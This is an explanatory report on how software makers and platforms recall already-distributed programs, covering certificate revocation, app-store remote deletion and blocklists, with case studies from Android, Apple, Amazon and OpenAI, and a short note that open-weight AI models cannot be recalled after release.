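# Remote kill switches and certificate revocation as precedents for recalling distributed software

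## What it takes to recall software that has already spread

A software recall is an attempt to disable or remove copies of a program that users already have. A maker may need one when it learns that a program is dangerous after copies have reached thousands or millions of machines it does not own. The program may be malware that a store's reviewers missed, it may have a serious flaw, or someone may have stolen the key the maker uses to sign its programs. The maker can usually stop distributing new copies within minutes, but it can act on installed copies only through a channel that someone built into the device or program beforehand, and only if that channel still works.

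An AI company that runs a model on servers it controls (a hosted model) can switch it off there, as in the suspension of two Claude models in June 2026. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model's weights (the numbers that make it up), and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody can recall them after release or roll back all the existing copies. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) therefore limits its plan for withdrawing dangerous models to those whose developer still controls access.

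### Five measures that pass for a recall

Delisting removes software from a store or site so that no one can newly download it there. Installed copies are unaffected and can still be copied. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that people who have downloaded a model's weights can still share them after a site such as Hugging Face takes them down. In remote removal, the platform (the company behind the operating system or app store) sends a command that deletes or disables an app already on the device.

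Revocation invalidates the certificate used to sign a program but does not change the program itself. It relies on devices to check the certificate and then refuse to install or open anything signed with it. A blocklist is a list of forbidden programs or certificates that the platform sends to devices ahead of time, so a device can check a program against its own copy without contacting anyone.

Expiry makes stopping the default. The software, or the certificate behind it, has permission to run until a set date, and the permission lapses unless it is renewed. This works even on a device that nobody can contact, because no order to stop has to reach it. However, the maker has to keep renewing every copy it wants to keep running, and a breakdown in the renewal service stops good copies along with bad ones.

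### Signatures, certificates and the news of a revocation

Revocation depends on code signing, which attaches a cryptographic signature to a program so that a device can check who published it and whether anyone has altered it. The publisher generates two linked keys, a private one it keeps secret and a public one it gives out. To sign a program, the publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs the hash with the private key. The publisher distributes the signature with the program. A device that receives the file recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the hash.

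A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since signing and that the signer held the private key. Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018), in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, call these two assurances integrity and source authentication. Neither means that the program is harmless, because a criminal with a valid key can also sign malware.

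The device still has to identify the key's owner. It does this using a certificate, a signed statement that binds a key to a named developer, company or website for a set period. A certificate authority (CA) issues the certificate after confirming the applicant's identity. Devices accept a CA's certificates because they already hold a trusted certificate for that CA or for another authority that vouches for it.

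Certificates expire after a few years at most, but people may want to use a program for much longer. Publishers therefore often add a trusted timestamp, a third party's proof of when the program was signed. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018), a study of signed Windows programs, explains that devices go on trusting a timestamped program if it was signed while the certificate was valid, so publishers don't have to re-sign and redistribute everything they have released. Devices also go on trusting timestamped malware after the certificate expires, so a CA that wants to cut it off has to revoke the certificate.

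When a certificate authority (CA) revokes a code-signing certificate, it has to choose the date from which the certificate counts as invalid. Programs with an earlier timestamp stay trusted. Suppose a CA issued a certificate in January and a thief began signing malware with it in March. An April revocation date would leave the March malware with a valid signature. Moving the date back to January would invalidate the signatures on all the malware, but also those on every legitimate program the publisher had signed with the certificate since then.

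News of the revocation then has to reach devices, which it can do through two standard channels. One is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a dated and signed list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. The CA publishes the list at regular intervals, and devices download it whole. In *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile*, the internet standard for such lists, Cooper, Santesson and colleagues (2008) count it as an advantage that a list can pass through untrusted servers, since the signature reveals any tampering.

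The other channel is a query about a single certificate. Santesson, Myers and colleagues (2013) specified it in *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (OCSP). ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by a developer of the Chrome browser, compares OCSP to calling a phone number listed in the certificate and getting a signed statement of whether the certificate is still good. The statement is valid for only a few days.

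A device sometimes cannot check whether a certificate has been revoked. It can then go ahead anyway (soft-fail) or refuse (hard-fail). ImperialViolet lists reasons why browsers avoided hard-fail, even though it seems more secure. Connections drop at random. Hotel networks block the query until the guest has logged in, and the login page may itself need a certificate check. Worst of all, an attacker who knocked a certificate authority's revocation server offline would take down every site that depended on it.

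Soft-fail also has a weakness, because an attacker who controls the victim's connection can block the query and keep using the revoked certificate. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* compares such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Kim and colleagues cite earlier measurements showing that some web clients did not check at all. The case for soft-fail is better for signed programs, because someone who emails a malicious program to a stranger can rarely also intercept that stranger's internet traffic, so the query will usually get through. ImperialViolet is otherwise scathing about online checks but supports them for signed programs.

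### From discovery to the copies left over

Kim and colleagues divide the work of revocation into discovering the abused certificate, revoking it and distributing notice of the revocation. Recalling software needs more stages, because a device can receive the notice and still run the program. Discovery lasts until the maker or the platform learns of the danger, and decision lasts until someone with the authority issues an order. Delivery brings the order to the device, and during enforcement the device blocks or deletes the program. Any copies that still run after that are residual copies.

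On 31 March 2026, an automated job that OpenAI used in signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used programming library. The job had access to the certificate used to sign ChatGPT Desktop and several other apps. In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (10 April 2026), OpenAI judged that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but it decided to treat it as compromised and revoke it on 8 May.

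OpenAI deliberately delayed revocation because it would also affect the genuine OpenAI apps that people used every day, and those users needed time to update. In the meantime, OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new notarizations under the old certificate. Notarization is Apple's automated scan and approval of Mac software distributed outside its App Store, and without it macOS would block a forged app unless the user chose to override the warning. OpenAI also committed to revoking sooner if it saw signs of misuse. This partial block allowed a grace period of 28 of the 38 days between the exposure and the planned revocation. On 13 May, after a second attack through another library, OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) announced a further change of certificates, with a deadline of 12 June.

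The effect of the revocation is less clear. OpenAI wrote in one passage of its April notice that macOS would block new downloads and launches of the old apps, but in another that macOS might block new downloads and first-time launches. The news outlet Axios also reported the narrower version in *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026). If that version is right, a copy that a user had already opened could keep running.

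Delivery and enforcement of a revocation order are particularly easy to confuse. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested them separately, using AI agents' permission to use tools such as file stores and databases. Eight gateways, which allow or refuse an agent's calls, held saved permissions. Two receivers each passed revocation orders to four of the gateways. The researchers cut only the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the order, so the revocation appeared to the sender to have succeeded. Its four gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in the whole test, and those calls changed real files and database rows.

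The proportion, just under half, was the same in every round because it follows from how the researchers divided the calls, so it does not estimate how often orders fail in practice. The researchers also give a short proof that applies more generally. Two runs can have identical records up to the moment when the receivers store the order, but in one run every gateway then enforces it, while in the other the order never reaches one gateway. Anyone who sees only those records must give the same verdict on both runs, and will be wrong about one of them. Liu and colleagues therefore count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed the block and a separate check of the files and databases, over a fixed period, finds no forbidden change.

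### Measuring speed and completeness

A recall takes as long as the combined time needed to discover the danger, decide to act, deliver the order and enforce it, so one long delay can outweigh the rest. Kim and colleagues studied certificates that CAs revoked during part of 2017 and measured the time from the first detection of malware signed with a certificate to the day the certificate appeared on a revocation list. The median was 38 days and the average 171. With delays that long, it hardly matters whether a device fetches the list every hour or every day.

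Delivery is the easiest delay to calculate. If a device checks for orders every T hours and an order goes out at a random time between checks, the device receives it after T/2 hours on average and T hours at worst. The CRL standard by Cooper and colleagues gives the worst case for revocation lists as an hour, a day or a week, depending on how often the CA issues them. For devices that fetch each new list at once, the averages would be half an hour, twelve hours and three and a half days. These figures assume the device is switched on and connected. A laptop that is switched off can't receive the order until someone turns it on, and a device with a saved OCSP answer may not check again for days.

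Completeness is the share of copies that the recall stops. A simple model needs three quantities. Let N be the number of copies in existence, r the share of them that the order can reach, and q the share of those reached that obey it. The recall then stops Nrq copies, and the number of residual copies is

N(1 − rq).

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an order to stop reaches 90% of 1,000,000 copies (r = 0.90) and works on 95% of those it reaches (q = 0.95). It stops 855,000 copies and leaves 145,000 running, or about one in seven. Of these, 100,000 never received the order and 45,000 received it without effect. Even if the order worked on every copy it reached, the 100,000 it missed would still be running. Getting the remainder down to 10,000 would require raising both r and q to about 0.995. If every device checks for the order once a day, at times spread evenly over 24 hours,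 only half of the 855,000 will have stopped after twelve hours, and 572,500 copies will still be running.

The two shares need different fixes. Devices that are offline or have updates turned off lower r, while bugs and users who click past a warning lower q. A maker who counts acknowledgements can easily mistake one problem for the other, or miss the shortfall, as the sender in the gateway experiment would have done. The formula also applies only to soft-fail, where every unreached copy keeps running. Under hard-fail, or with a permission that expires, many of those copies would stop without any order, but so would harmless programs on every device that had lost its connection.

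When a model's weights are on a privately owned computer with no channel back to the developer, r is zero and all N copies remain. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as coming with "no undo button".

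## How app stores delete apps from people's devices

A phone that runs Google's version of Android keeps a connection open to Google's servers, and Google can use that connection to delete an app without the owner's help. Google built this feature to remove malicious apps that had got into its own store, then called Android Market and now called Google Play.

### One connection for installing and deleting

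Jon Oberheide, a security researcher, worked out how the system operated by studying the Market's software and watching messages arrive on his own phone. His *Remote Kill and Install on Google Android* (2010) describes a background service on the phone that kept an encrypted connection to Google's chat servers open at all times. The service sent regular signals to keep the connection alive and reconnected whenever the phone moved to another network.

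Ordinary installations already depended on this connection. When a user tapped "Install" in the Market, Google's servers pushed an INSTALL_ASSET message to the phone, which downloaded and installed the app. To remove an app, Google sent a REMOVE_ASSET message over the same connection, the Market software uninstalled the app, and the user saw a notification.

Google pushes the removal order, so a connected phone receives it almost immediately instead of waiting for its next scheduled check. Weintraub (2011) noted in *Google to throw the kill switch on malicious apps* that users could prevent a removal only by staying out of range.

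Oberheide didn't object to remote removal, but he worried about the install message. An attacker who impersonated Google on a phone's connection might forge INSTALL_ASSET messages and put malware on that phone. An attacker who broke into Google's servers could do the same to many phones.

Google first used remote removal in June 2010, on two of Oberheide's apps. He had written a program called RootStrap that regularly contacted his server and ran whatever code it found there. He wanted to show that an attacker could get a harmless-looking app onto many phones, wait for someone to discover a new flaw in Android, and exploit it before phone companies sent out a fix. One version posed as a preview of a *Twilight* film and drew about 200 downloads in a day. None of the code he sent to it was malicious.

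Google asked Oberheide to withdraw the apps from the Market, and he did. Later that day his phone notified him that Google had removed them. In Google's public statement, *Exercising Our Remote Application Removal Feature*, Cannings (2010) explained that most users had already uninstalled the apps and that Google had deleted the remaining copies to finish the clean-up. A Google spokesperson said a few hundred users were affected, according to Dark Reading's *Google Remotely Deletes Two Apps From Android Phones*. The case was easy because the apps did no damage and their author was cooperating.

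### DroidDream, March 2011

Remote deletion was harder the first time it was used against real malware. Attackers had hidden malware, which researchers called DroidDream, in copies of legitimate Android apps and uploaded the copies to the Market.

Google's Android team learned of the apps on the evening of Tuesday 1 March 2011. According to the company's account in *An Update on Android Market Security* (Cannings, 2011), it identified the apps and removed them from the store within minutes. It also suspended the developer accounts and contacted the police. However, LinuxInsider's *Google Remote-Detonates Dirty Apps, Promises to Do Better* reported that a developer had been trying to alert Google for more than a week. That is hard to reconcile with the security company Symantec's estimate that the apps had been available for four days, reported in *Google Targets Android Malware Using Kill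 Switch* (Claburn, 2011).

Installed copies stayed on phones until Saturday 5 March, when Google announced that it was removing them remotely and would email affected users over the next 72 hours. Delisting took minutes, but remote removal began about four days after the alert, even though a removal message could have reached most connected phones almost at once. Google's spokesperson declined to explain the 72 hours to LinuxInsider. The company may have needed part of the delay to prepare a repair tool, because deleting the apps did not undo what they had done.

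DroidDream used two known flaws to break out of Android's sandbox, the barrier that separates an app from the rest of the phone. It then installed a second program as part of the operating system, where the user could not see or uninstall it without special permission. Deleting the original app left this second program in place. Google therefore sent affected phones the "Android Market Security Tool March 2011", which reversed the exploit automatically. Google also promised users a second email within 24 hours of the repair.

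Claburn reported that Jon Larimer, a researcher at IBM, still advised owners to factory-reset their phones because malware with full control could have installed other hidden components. The repair also left the original flaws open to other attackers. Google had fixed them in Android 2.2.2, but Weintraub wrote that almost no devices had the fix because manufacturers and phone networks had little incentive to update phones they had already sold.

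Published counts of the DroidDream apps range from 21 to 58, mostly because people kept finding more. A Reddit user spotted the first 21, and a security firm then found another 30. The total of 51 is consistent with the "more than 50" in Lookout's *DroidDream Malware* (2011) and close to Symantec's 52. *Google Remotely Wipes Malware From Android Handsets* (Boulton, 2011) gives 58, which was also Google's own figure. This is probably the best count, because Google had the store's records.

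Estimates of the number of downloads vary more. ITPro's *Rogue apps sneak into Android Market* cited a range of 50,000 to 200,000 from the news site Android Police. Symantec gave the same range, so the two estimates may share an origin. Google later gave a higher figure, which Benton Institute's *Google Takes Heat Over App Security* summarised as 58 apps downloaded to around 260,000 devices.

The figure of 260,000 is an upper limit on the number of compromised phones. Google's spokesperson told LinuxInsider that the malware started only when someone opened the app, and that the company did not know how many people had done so. Phones with Android 2.2.2 or later were immune. Google did not say in its 5 March statement how many phones the removal order reached or how many it cleaned, so both r and q in the formula for residual copies are unknown.

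A year later, Lockheimer (2012) announced in *Android and Security* that Google had begun scanning the Market automatically for malware. He repeated that Google retained the power to remove apps from devices remotely. He also wrote that Android's design kept malware from modifying the system or hiding from users, although DroidDream had done both on older phones.

### What happens when the user has to delete the app

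*A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (Shen, Vervier and Stringhini, 2021) measured how long harmful apps last on phones and in stores. It used records from a Norton security app on 11.7 million devices, covering 416 days between 1 January 2019 and 20 February 2020. For each app it flagged, the Norton product recorded the date, the file's hash and the program that had installed it, which often identified the store. An app counted as harmful if at least four antivirus products on the checking service VirusTotal also flagged it, so the count included intrusive advertising software as well as malware. About 3.7 million of the devices had at least one such app.

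The Norton product could not delete apps itself, because Android treats third-party security products as ordinary apps, which can only warn the user and ask them to uninstall the app. The study therefore measures how well a recall works when the device's owner has to carry it out.

The researchers measured how long an app persisted on a phone as the time between the first and last detection of the same file there. They averaged these times within each malware family (a group of apps with related code) on each device, and then across devices. The average was 20.2 days in the detailed results but 24 days in the abstract, and they don't explain the difference. Malware lasted 20.3 days on average, compared with 13.1 days for software that was merely unwanted.

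The average time that malware stayed on a phone varied widely between families. Koler, which displayed fake FBI warnings, lasted about half an hour, and Locker, which locked the screen, lasted about four hours. Autoins, which was less conspicuous, lasted 22 days. Shen and colleagues speculate that people quickly deleted apps that disrupted their use of the phone. Trust in the store may matter too. In one family that imitated banking and antivirus apps, those from Google Play stayed on phones for an average of 29 days, compared with 15 days for the family as a whole.

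A few very long stays also pull the averages up. In the Smsreg family, the mean stay was 2.4 days, with about 471,000 devices at or below it and some 34,000 above it. The longest stay was more than 413 days, nearly the whole study.

For each store, the researchers measured the time between the first and last installation of a file from that store on any device in the sample. One altered app, for example, was first installed from Google Play on 4 September 2019 and last installed from there on 27 January 2020, a span of 145 days. The average for Google Play was 77.6 days, and the abstract gives 34 days for other stores. The table shows the average for each of the six largest stores, and for apps that had moved to that store from another.

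| Store | All harmful apps (days) | Apps that came from another store (days) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Google Play | 77.6 | 57.9 |
| Bazaar | 65.8 | 63.8 |
| Samsung | 52.6 | 23.7 |
| Huawei | 30.0 | 63.5 |
| Xiaomi | 29.9 | 10.4 |
| Oppo | 28.3 | 10.3 |

These figures are lower bounds, because a store could have offered an app before anyone in the sample installed it and after the last person did. They also don't measure how quickly Google responded to warnings, since they count from Norton's first detection, when Google might not yet have known about the app. The comparison between stores is less reliable than it looks. If more of the sampled devices used Google Play, the sample was more likely to include early and late installations from there, which would lengthen Google Play's average.

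Another difficulty is that every new version of an app has a different hash, so a developer who replaced one version with another would make the old file disappear without any action by the store. The researchers found 1,349 apps on Google Play that kept their names but had versions in different malware families. On average, those apps lasted 250 days in the store.

Some harmful apps appeared in one store after they were last seen in another. The paper's introduction gives their number as 3,553 and its results section as 3,533, but either is under 2% of the 197,000 files that the researchers could trace to an installer. The altered app that spent 145 days on Google Play had already reached five devices in all through Oppo's store and then Vivo's. It reached 215 through Google Play. Apps that moved usually lasted less time in the new store, perhaps because security companies already recognised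 them, but in Huawei's store they lasted about twice as long as the store's average.

Harmful apps also spread when people changed phones. Samsung's transfer tool, which copies apps and data from an old phone to a new one, installed about 14,000 different harmful apps on 35,557 new devices in the sample, where they lasted 93 days on average. Such tools can copy an app to new phones after a store has withdrawn it, so the number of copies can still grow.

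The study provides little evidence about Google's own removals. An app could disappear from the data because its owner uninstalled it, Google deleted it, or the owner stopped using the phone or the Norton product. The researchers acknowledge that they could not see some actions by Play Protect, Google's built-in security service. They also kept only files they had seen at least twice on the same device, which would exclude many apps that Google or the user deleted promptly and so tend to raise the average time apps appeared to stay installed. Everyone in the sample had installed a security product and agreed to share data, so they may be more careful than most people.

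### Play Protect and apps from outside the store

Play Protect can delete apps without relying on the user because it is part of the platform. According to Google's *On-device protections*, it scans every app on a phone once a day, including apps from outside Google Play. It automatically removes the most harmful apps and disables less harmful ones. A disabled app stays on the phone with its data but cannot run unless the user re-enables it. In other cases, Play Protect only asks the user to uninstall the app. An offline phone can still recognise some well-known malware, and it runs a full scan when it reconnects.

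On a connected phone, Play Protect's daily scan alone would find an app within a day of Google classing it as harmful, whereas Norton's warnings took about three weeks. But users can switch Play Protect off, according to Google's help pages, and it then can't find or remove the copies on their phones.

The published numbers don't show how many copies of an app remain on devices after a removal. For example, Google reports how many apps Play Protect scans (over 350 billion a day) and how many new malicious apps from outside Google Play it found in 2025 (more than 27 million).

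Malware that comes with the device is harder to remove than an app. In November 2026, Google disrupted a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. The Hacker News reported in *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026) that Google had linked the botnet to a backdoor in the manufacturer's firmware, the software built into the box. Bonggolto (2026) warned in *Google takes down a massive Android TV botnet* that the infected boxes remained dangerous after the takedown.

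Google is also trying to stop removed malware from coming back under another name. In August 2025 it announced developer verification, which requires developers to prove their identity and register their apps before people can install them normally on certified Android devices. The company argues that bans are more effective when developers can't simply return under a new identity. Google (2025) reported finding over 50 times more malware from apps sideloaded from the internet (installed from outside an app store) than from apps on Google Play.

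The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for installations from the seven stores listed in Google's *Android developer verification* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that the rule will start to apply worldwide in January 2027 and will extend to every source over several months. By Google's count, registered apps already make up over 99% of Android installations, but almost all malware could be in the rest.

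Verification controls new installations and doesn't recall old ones. *Google’s new Android sideloading rules are live* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that apps installed before the rule keep working and that phones do not delete them. But Google's *Frequently asked questions* says that users can't update an unregistered app in the normal way. They have to install the update with a developer tool called ADB or go through an "advanced flow", which involves a restart, a one-day wait and several warnings. People who do neither will keep running the old version, with any security flaws it has.

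### When a store only stops new downloads

TikTok's removal from US app stores in January 2025 had a similar effect. A US law required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or face a ban from 19 January. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their US stores on the evening of the 18th. Apple told customers that the app would stay on devices that already had it, but that they could not update it, or reinstall it after deleting it. Some people listed phones with TikTok installed for sale at inflated prices.

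Nearly all the installed copies stopped working at once that evening because TikTok had shut off its own service to US users, and the app couldn't do much without TikTok's servers. TikTok restored the service the next day, after President-elect Trump promised to delay enforcement of the law. Apple and Google did not put the app back in their stores until 13 February, so for more than three weeks people who had kept the app could use it, but nobody in the US could download it from either store.

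A store can combine delisting with a warning. When Google removes an app from Google Play because it may access personal information, Play Protect alerts people who have it installed and offers to uninstall it. This leaves the decision to the user, as Norton's warnings did.

### Extensions, and a mistaken removal

Stores for extensions, small programs that add features to a browser or code editor, often disable or uninstall copies on users' devices as well as delisting them. In February 2021 Google removed The Great Suspender, an extension with about two million users, from the Chrome Web Store over malware. It also disabled installed copies, and Chrome told users why. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, checks a blocklist of malicious extensions and automatically uninstalls any that a user has.

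Automatic removal reaches just as many devices when the decision to remove something is wrong. In February 2025 outside researchers reported suspicious code in Material Theme and Material Theme Icons, two extensions that change the appearance of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor and had about nine million installations between them. Microsoft's own reviewers agreed, so the company removed the extensions, and the editor then uninstalled them from users' machines. In March Microsoft concluded that it had made a mistake, apologised to the developer and restored the extensions.

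Microsoft could undo that error because the extensions were still available to reinstall and held little that users could lose. Deleting an app along with someone's work would be harder to undo. Google disables less dangerous apps and keeps their data, so a user can turn a wrongly blocked app back on.

### Deleting things for other reasons

A company that can delete malware from users' devices can also delete things that users want to keep. In July 2009 Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers. A publisher had sold them through Amazon's store without the US rights. Amazon refunded the buyers but didn't ask them before deleting the books. One buyer, a high-school student named Justin Gawronski, sued because his notes for an assignment were useless without the pages they referred to.

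Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, apologised within days, and the company offered to restore the books. In a settlement that autumn, Amazon promised not to delete or alter books remotely on Kindles in the United States, with four exceptions. It could still do so if the user consented, if the user sought a refund or failed to pay, if a court or regulator ordered it, or if it was reasonably necessary to protect the user, the device or the network, for instance from malicious code.

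Amazon's promise ruled out a repeat of the Orwell deletion on the company's own initiative, but a company can promise little when a government wants something deleted. The Register's *Google can kill or install apps on citizen Androids* made this point about Google's removal system in 2010: the law can compel a company to use such a power even if it has said it will not. Technical safeguards against forged orders do not stop a genuine order that the company is legally required to send.

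Developer verification has revived the argument. The campaign Keep Android Open overstates the rule when it warns Android users that "your phone is about to stop being yours" and says that the rule will apply to every device with no opt-out. Users can still bypass the check through the advanced flow or ADB. But in June 2026 Google began automatically installing the registration-checking service on most Android devices, and Google decides which developers count as verified and how difficult it will be to bypass the check.

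## How Apple disables a developer's apps by revoking a certificate

Apple can block apps that it never distributed. Developers who offer Mac software outside Apple's App Store need a Developer ID certificate from Apple if they want their apps to open without security warnings. Companies that write iPhone apps for their own staff need a similar certificate. If Apple revokes either certificate, devices stop opening all the apps the developer signed with it, including harmless ones, whereas Google's removal message deletes a single app.

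### Signing and notarization on a Mac

Apple signs every app in its App Store. Since macOS 10.15, released in 2019, other Mac apps have needed both a developer's signature and notarization to open under the default settings, according to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*. The developer signs the app with its Developer ID. To have the app notarized, someone, usually the developer, sends Apple a copy to scan. If the app passes, Apple issues a ticket and keeps it on its servers. The developer can also attach ("staple") the ticket to the app so that a Mac can verify it offline.

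When someone first opens a downloaded app, Gatekeeper, a part of macOS, verifies that the app comes from an identified developer, that Apple has notarized it and that nobody has changed it. Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS* explains that users can override Gatekeeper or turn it off, unless an organisation that manages the Mac has locked the setting.

*How Monterey checks apps and executable code* (2022), from the Mac blog The Eclectic Light Company, describes what macOS does on later launches of an app. macOS first looks up the app's hash in a local database to see whether this Mac has run the same code before. It then looks for the saved result of an earlier check on the developer's certificate. If a check within about the last 12 hours found the certificate good, the app opens. Otherwise, macOS sends an OCSP query to Apple.

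Code without a developer certificate skips the query, and macOS only scans it for known malware. People who don't want Apple to learn which apps they use can therefore replace a developer's signature with an "ad hoc" one, which isn't linked to any certificate. The blog describes this as easy. The same trick would presumably keep many revoked apps running, so revocation works poorly against an owner determined to keep the software.

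### Revoking one version of an app

Apple can also revoke the notarization of a single version of an app. Apple's *Notarization* describes how the company creates a revocation ticket, which identifies the app by its hash, and sends it to Macs through its cloud service. Gatekeeper checks for a revocation ticket when the app launches and, if it finds one, blocks the app, even though the original approval is still stapled to it.

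These records amount to a blocklist of individual programs. A Mac can use them to block an app while offline, which an online certificate check can't do, but only if it received the app's record before it went offline.

Notarization tickets give Apple a more precise response than revoking the certificate when someone steals a developer's signing key. Twocanoes' *Apple ramps up fight against malware with notarization stapling and hardening* pointed out that Apple could revoke the tickets of the unauthorised apps without affecting the developer's genuine apps. However, Apple has to know about a forgery to revoke its ticket, while revoking the certificate also covers forgeries that nobody has found yet.

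### How quickly a revocation arrives

Apple says in its guidance that it sends out revocation tickets much more often than updates to XProtect, the malware scanner built into macOS, but it doesn't say how long a ticket takes to arrive.

Macs apparently used to keep a local list of revoked certificates, which Apple updated no more than once every couple of weeks. A revocation could therefore take two weeks or more to reach all active Macs, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac*. An online check lets a Mac block an app within minutes.

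Outsiders had trouble working out when Apple made the change. In October 2020, The Eclectic Light Company's *How does your Mac know when Apple revokes a developer certificate?* reported that Apple had last updated the old list in August 2019. The blog had found a background task, initially set to run every three days, and inferred that it fetched a newer list. The fact that Macs were sending queries as people opened their apps became widely known only in November, when Apple's server failed.

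The few-minute figure applies to a Mac with no recent saved answer. If a Mac keeps each answer for 12 hours and someone opens the app often, a revocation at a random moment takes effect after six hours on average and 12 at most. An app that is already open does not go through the launch check until someone reopens it.

Fast delivery also makes mistakes more harmful. In October 2020 an accidental revocation affected some old HP printer software, which The Eclectic Light Company cites as an example of how quickly Macs now respond. A few months earlier, Apple had wrongly revoked the developer Charlie Monroe's certificates, as it later admitted, and connected Macs could not run his software. Under the old fortnightly list, Apple might have corrected such errors before they reached most Macs.

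### The outage of 12 November 2020

Apple's certificate check is soft-fail, meaning that apps open unchecked if a Mac is offline or something blocks its connection to Apple's server. This fallback failed on 12 November 2020.

When Apple released macOS Big Sur, demand overwhelmed the network that delivered it. According to Daring Fireball's *MacOS Big Sur Launch Overwhelmed Apple's CDN* (2020), the OCSP server then stopped responding, although Macs could still connect to it. The macOS process that checks certificates, trustd, could handle a missing connection but not a connection to a server that didn't respond.

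For a few hours, app icons bounced indefinitely at the edge of the screen when people tried to open them, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Apple honour its promises on OCSP certificate checks?*, published a year later. The problem also affected Macs running older versions of the operating system, and a Mac with no internet connection was better off than one with a good connection.

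Browser makers had rejected hard-fail partly to avoid outages of this kind. Apple had rejected it too, but a soft-fail check still needs a time limit. Without one, the check has much the same effect as hard-fail when the server doesn't respond.

The outage also drew attention to a privacy problem with checking certificates online. Each query contained a hash of the developer's certificate, and Macs sent it unencrypted. EFF, a digital rights group, said that anyone watching the network could learn whose software a person was opening. The query revealed the most when the developer had one main app. For example, a query about the Tor Project's certificate almost certainly meant that someone was opening its anonymous browser.

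EFF also explained that Apple couldn't just turn the queries off, because Macs would then have opened malware whose certificates Apple had already revoked. EFF accepted the criticism that Apple had chosen between privacy and safety for its users, but also accepted the reply that people shouldn't have to understand certificate checks to use a computer.

Apple responded on 16 November that it had stopped logging the internet addresses of Macs that sent queries and would delete any it had collected. It also promised that over the following year it would encrypt the queries, protect the system against server failures and let users opt out.

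Encrypting the queries was complicated because an encrypted connection relies on its own certificate, which a Mac may also need to check. But by early 2022, the blog reported, Macs were sending their queries to a new, encrypted server. macOS also no longer waited for a reply before letting an app load and run. If the server didn't respond, macOS tried 40 to 50 times in rapid succession while the app ran.

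An outage should therefore no longer freeze apps, but the change weakens the check because a malicious program could start running before the Mac detects that Apple has revoked the program's certificate. The blog expressed uncertainty about what macOS would do then.

Apple never added the opt-out it had promised. *Apple Memory Holes OCSP Preference* (2023) documented that Apple had deleted the list of planned changes from its support page by 26 September 2023. The developer Jeff Johnson, whose research had helped explain the outage, later called the broken promise "shameful". Apple's current guide, *Review Gatekeeper security technology and runtime protection*, still describes online checks for revoked certificates and mentions no setting that turns off only those checks. Privacy campaigners have a fair complaint, although revocations wouldn't have reached Macs that opted out. Owners can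 still block the queries with a firewall, but few are likely to.

### Facebook and Google, January 2019

Large companies can put their own apps on employees' iPhones without going through the App Store. They sign these apps with an enterprise certificate from Apple, and one certificate can cover all of them. In January 2019 Apple revoked Facebook's and Google's certificates within about two days of each other.

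The news site TechCrunch revealed that Facebook was paying people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install a research app that monitored their browsing and phone use. Facebook had signed the app with its enterprise certificate, which Apple allows companies to use only for internal apps. In a statement quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Shut Down All of Facebook's Internal Apps When Revoking Enterprise Certificate* (2019), Apple called this a "clear breach" and said it had revoked the certificate to protect users and their data.

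Facebook's employees arrived at work on Wednesday 30 January to find that their apps for transport, ordering lunch and testing unreleased software had all stopped working, according to TidBITS's *Apple Shuts Down Facebook's Internal Apps Due to Flagrant Policy Violations*. The New York Times's *Apple Shows Facebook Who Has the Power in an App Dispute* reported that the revocation immediately cut off 35,000 workers. Apple restored Facebook's access on Thursday, after about 24 hours according to Bloomberg News' *Apple said to take action on Google apps following Facebook* (2019). VentureBeat's *Apple restores Facebook's enterprise certificate after revoking it* dates the revocation to Tuesday, which would make the interruption longer, but most reports date it to Wednesday.

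The speed is surprising, given how iPhones used to check certificates. Under iOS 7, a phone checked an app's certificate with Apple's server when someone first opened the app, then saved the result for three to seven days. It didn't check again until that result had expired and the phone had restarted. Under those rules, many of Facebook's apps would have kept working throughout the dispute. Apple may have changed the check by 2019, or the reports may have omitted employees whose apps still opened.

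Apple then revoked Google's certificate on Thursday 31 January. Google had used it for Screenwise Meter, an app that also collected data from people's iPhones, but had already disabled the app and apologised. Employees lost test versions of Gmail and Google Maps, along with their transport and food apps, and one person told Bloomberg that security alerts were limited too. Apple restored the certificate after roughly five hours, according to AppleInsider's *Apple restores Google enterprise developer certificate after five-hour ban*. TechCrunch's *Apple restores Google's internal iOS apps after certificate misuse punishment* (2019) confirmed the restoration at 7 p.m. Pacific time.

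One offending app at each company had caused all of its internal iPhone apps to stop working. Bloomberg noted that both companies could probably have avoided this by signing the research apps with separate certificates. The public was largely unaffected, because consumer apps come through the App Store. WRAL TechWire reported that Facebook released a new version of its main iPhone app on Thursday morning, while its internal apps were still down.

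The revocations did little to recall the two research apps, since Google had already disabled its app and Facebook had said it was withdrawing its own. They worked better as a punishment, and Meyer (2019), in *Apple Makes Nice With Google and Facebook*, described them as retaliation. Restoring access may also have been slower than removing it, because Facebook said it was still getting its internal apps running again after Apple gave back the certificate.

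### OpenAI's revocation of May 2026

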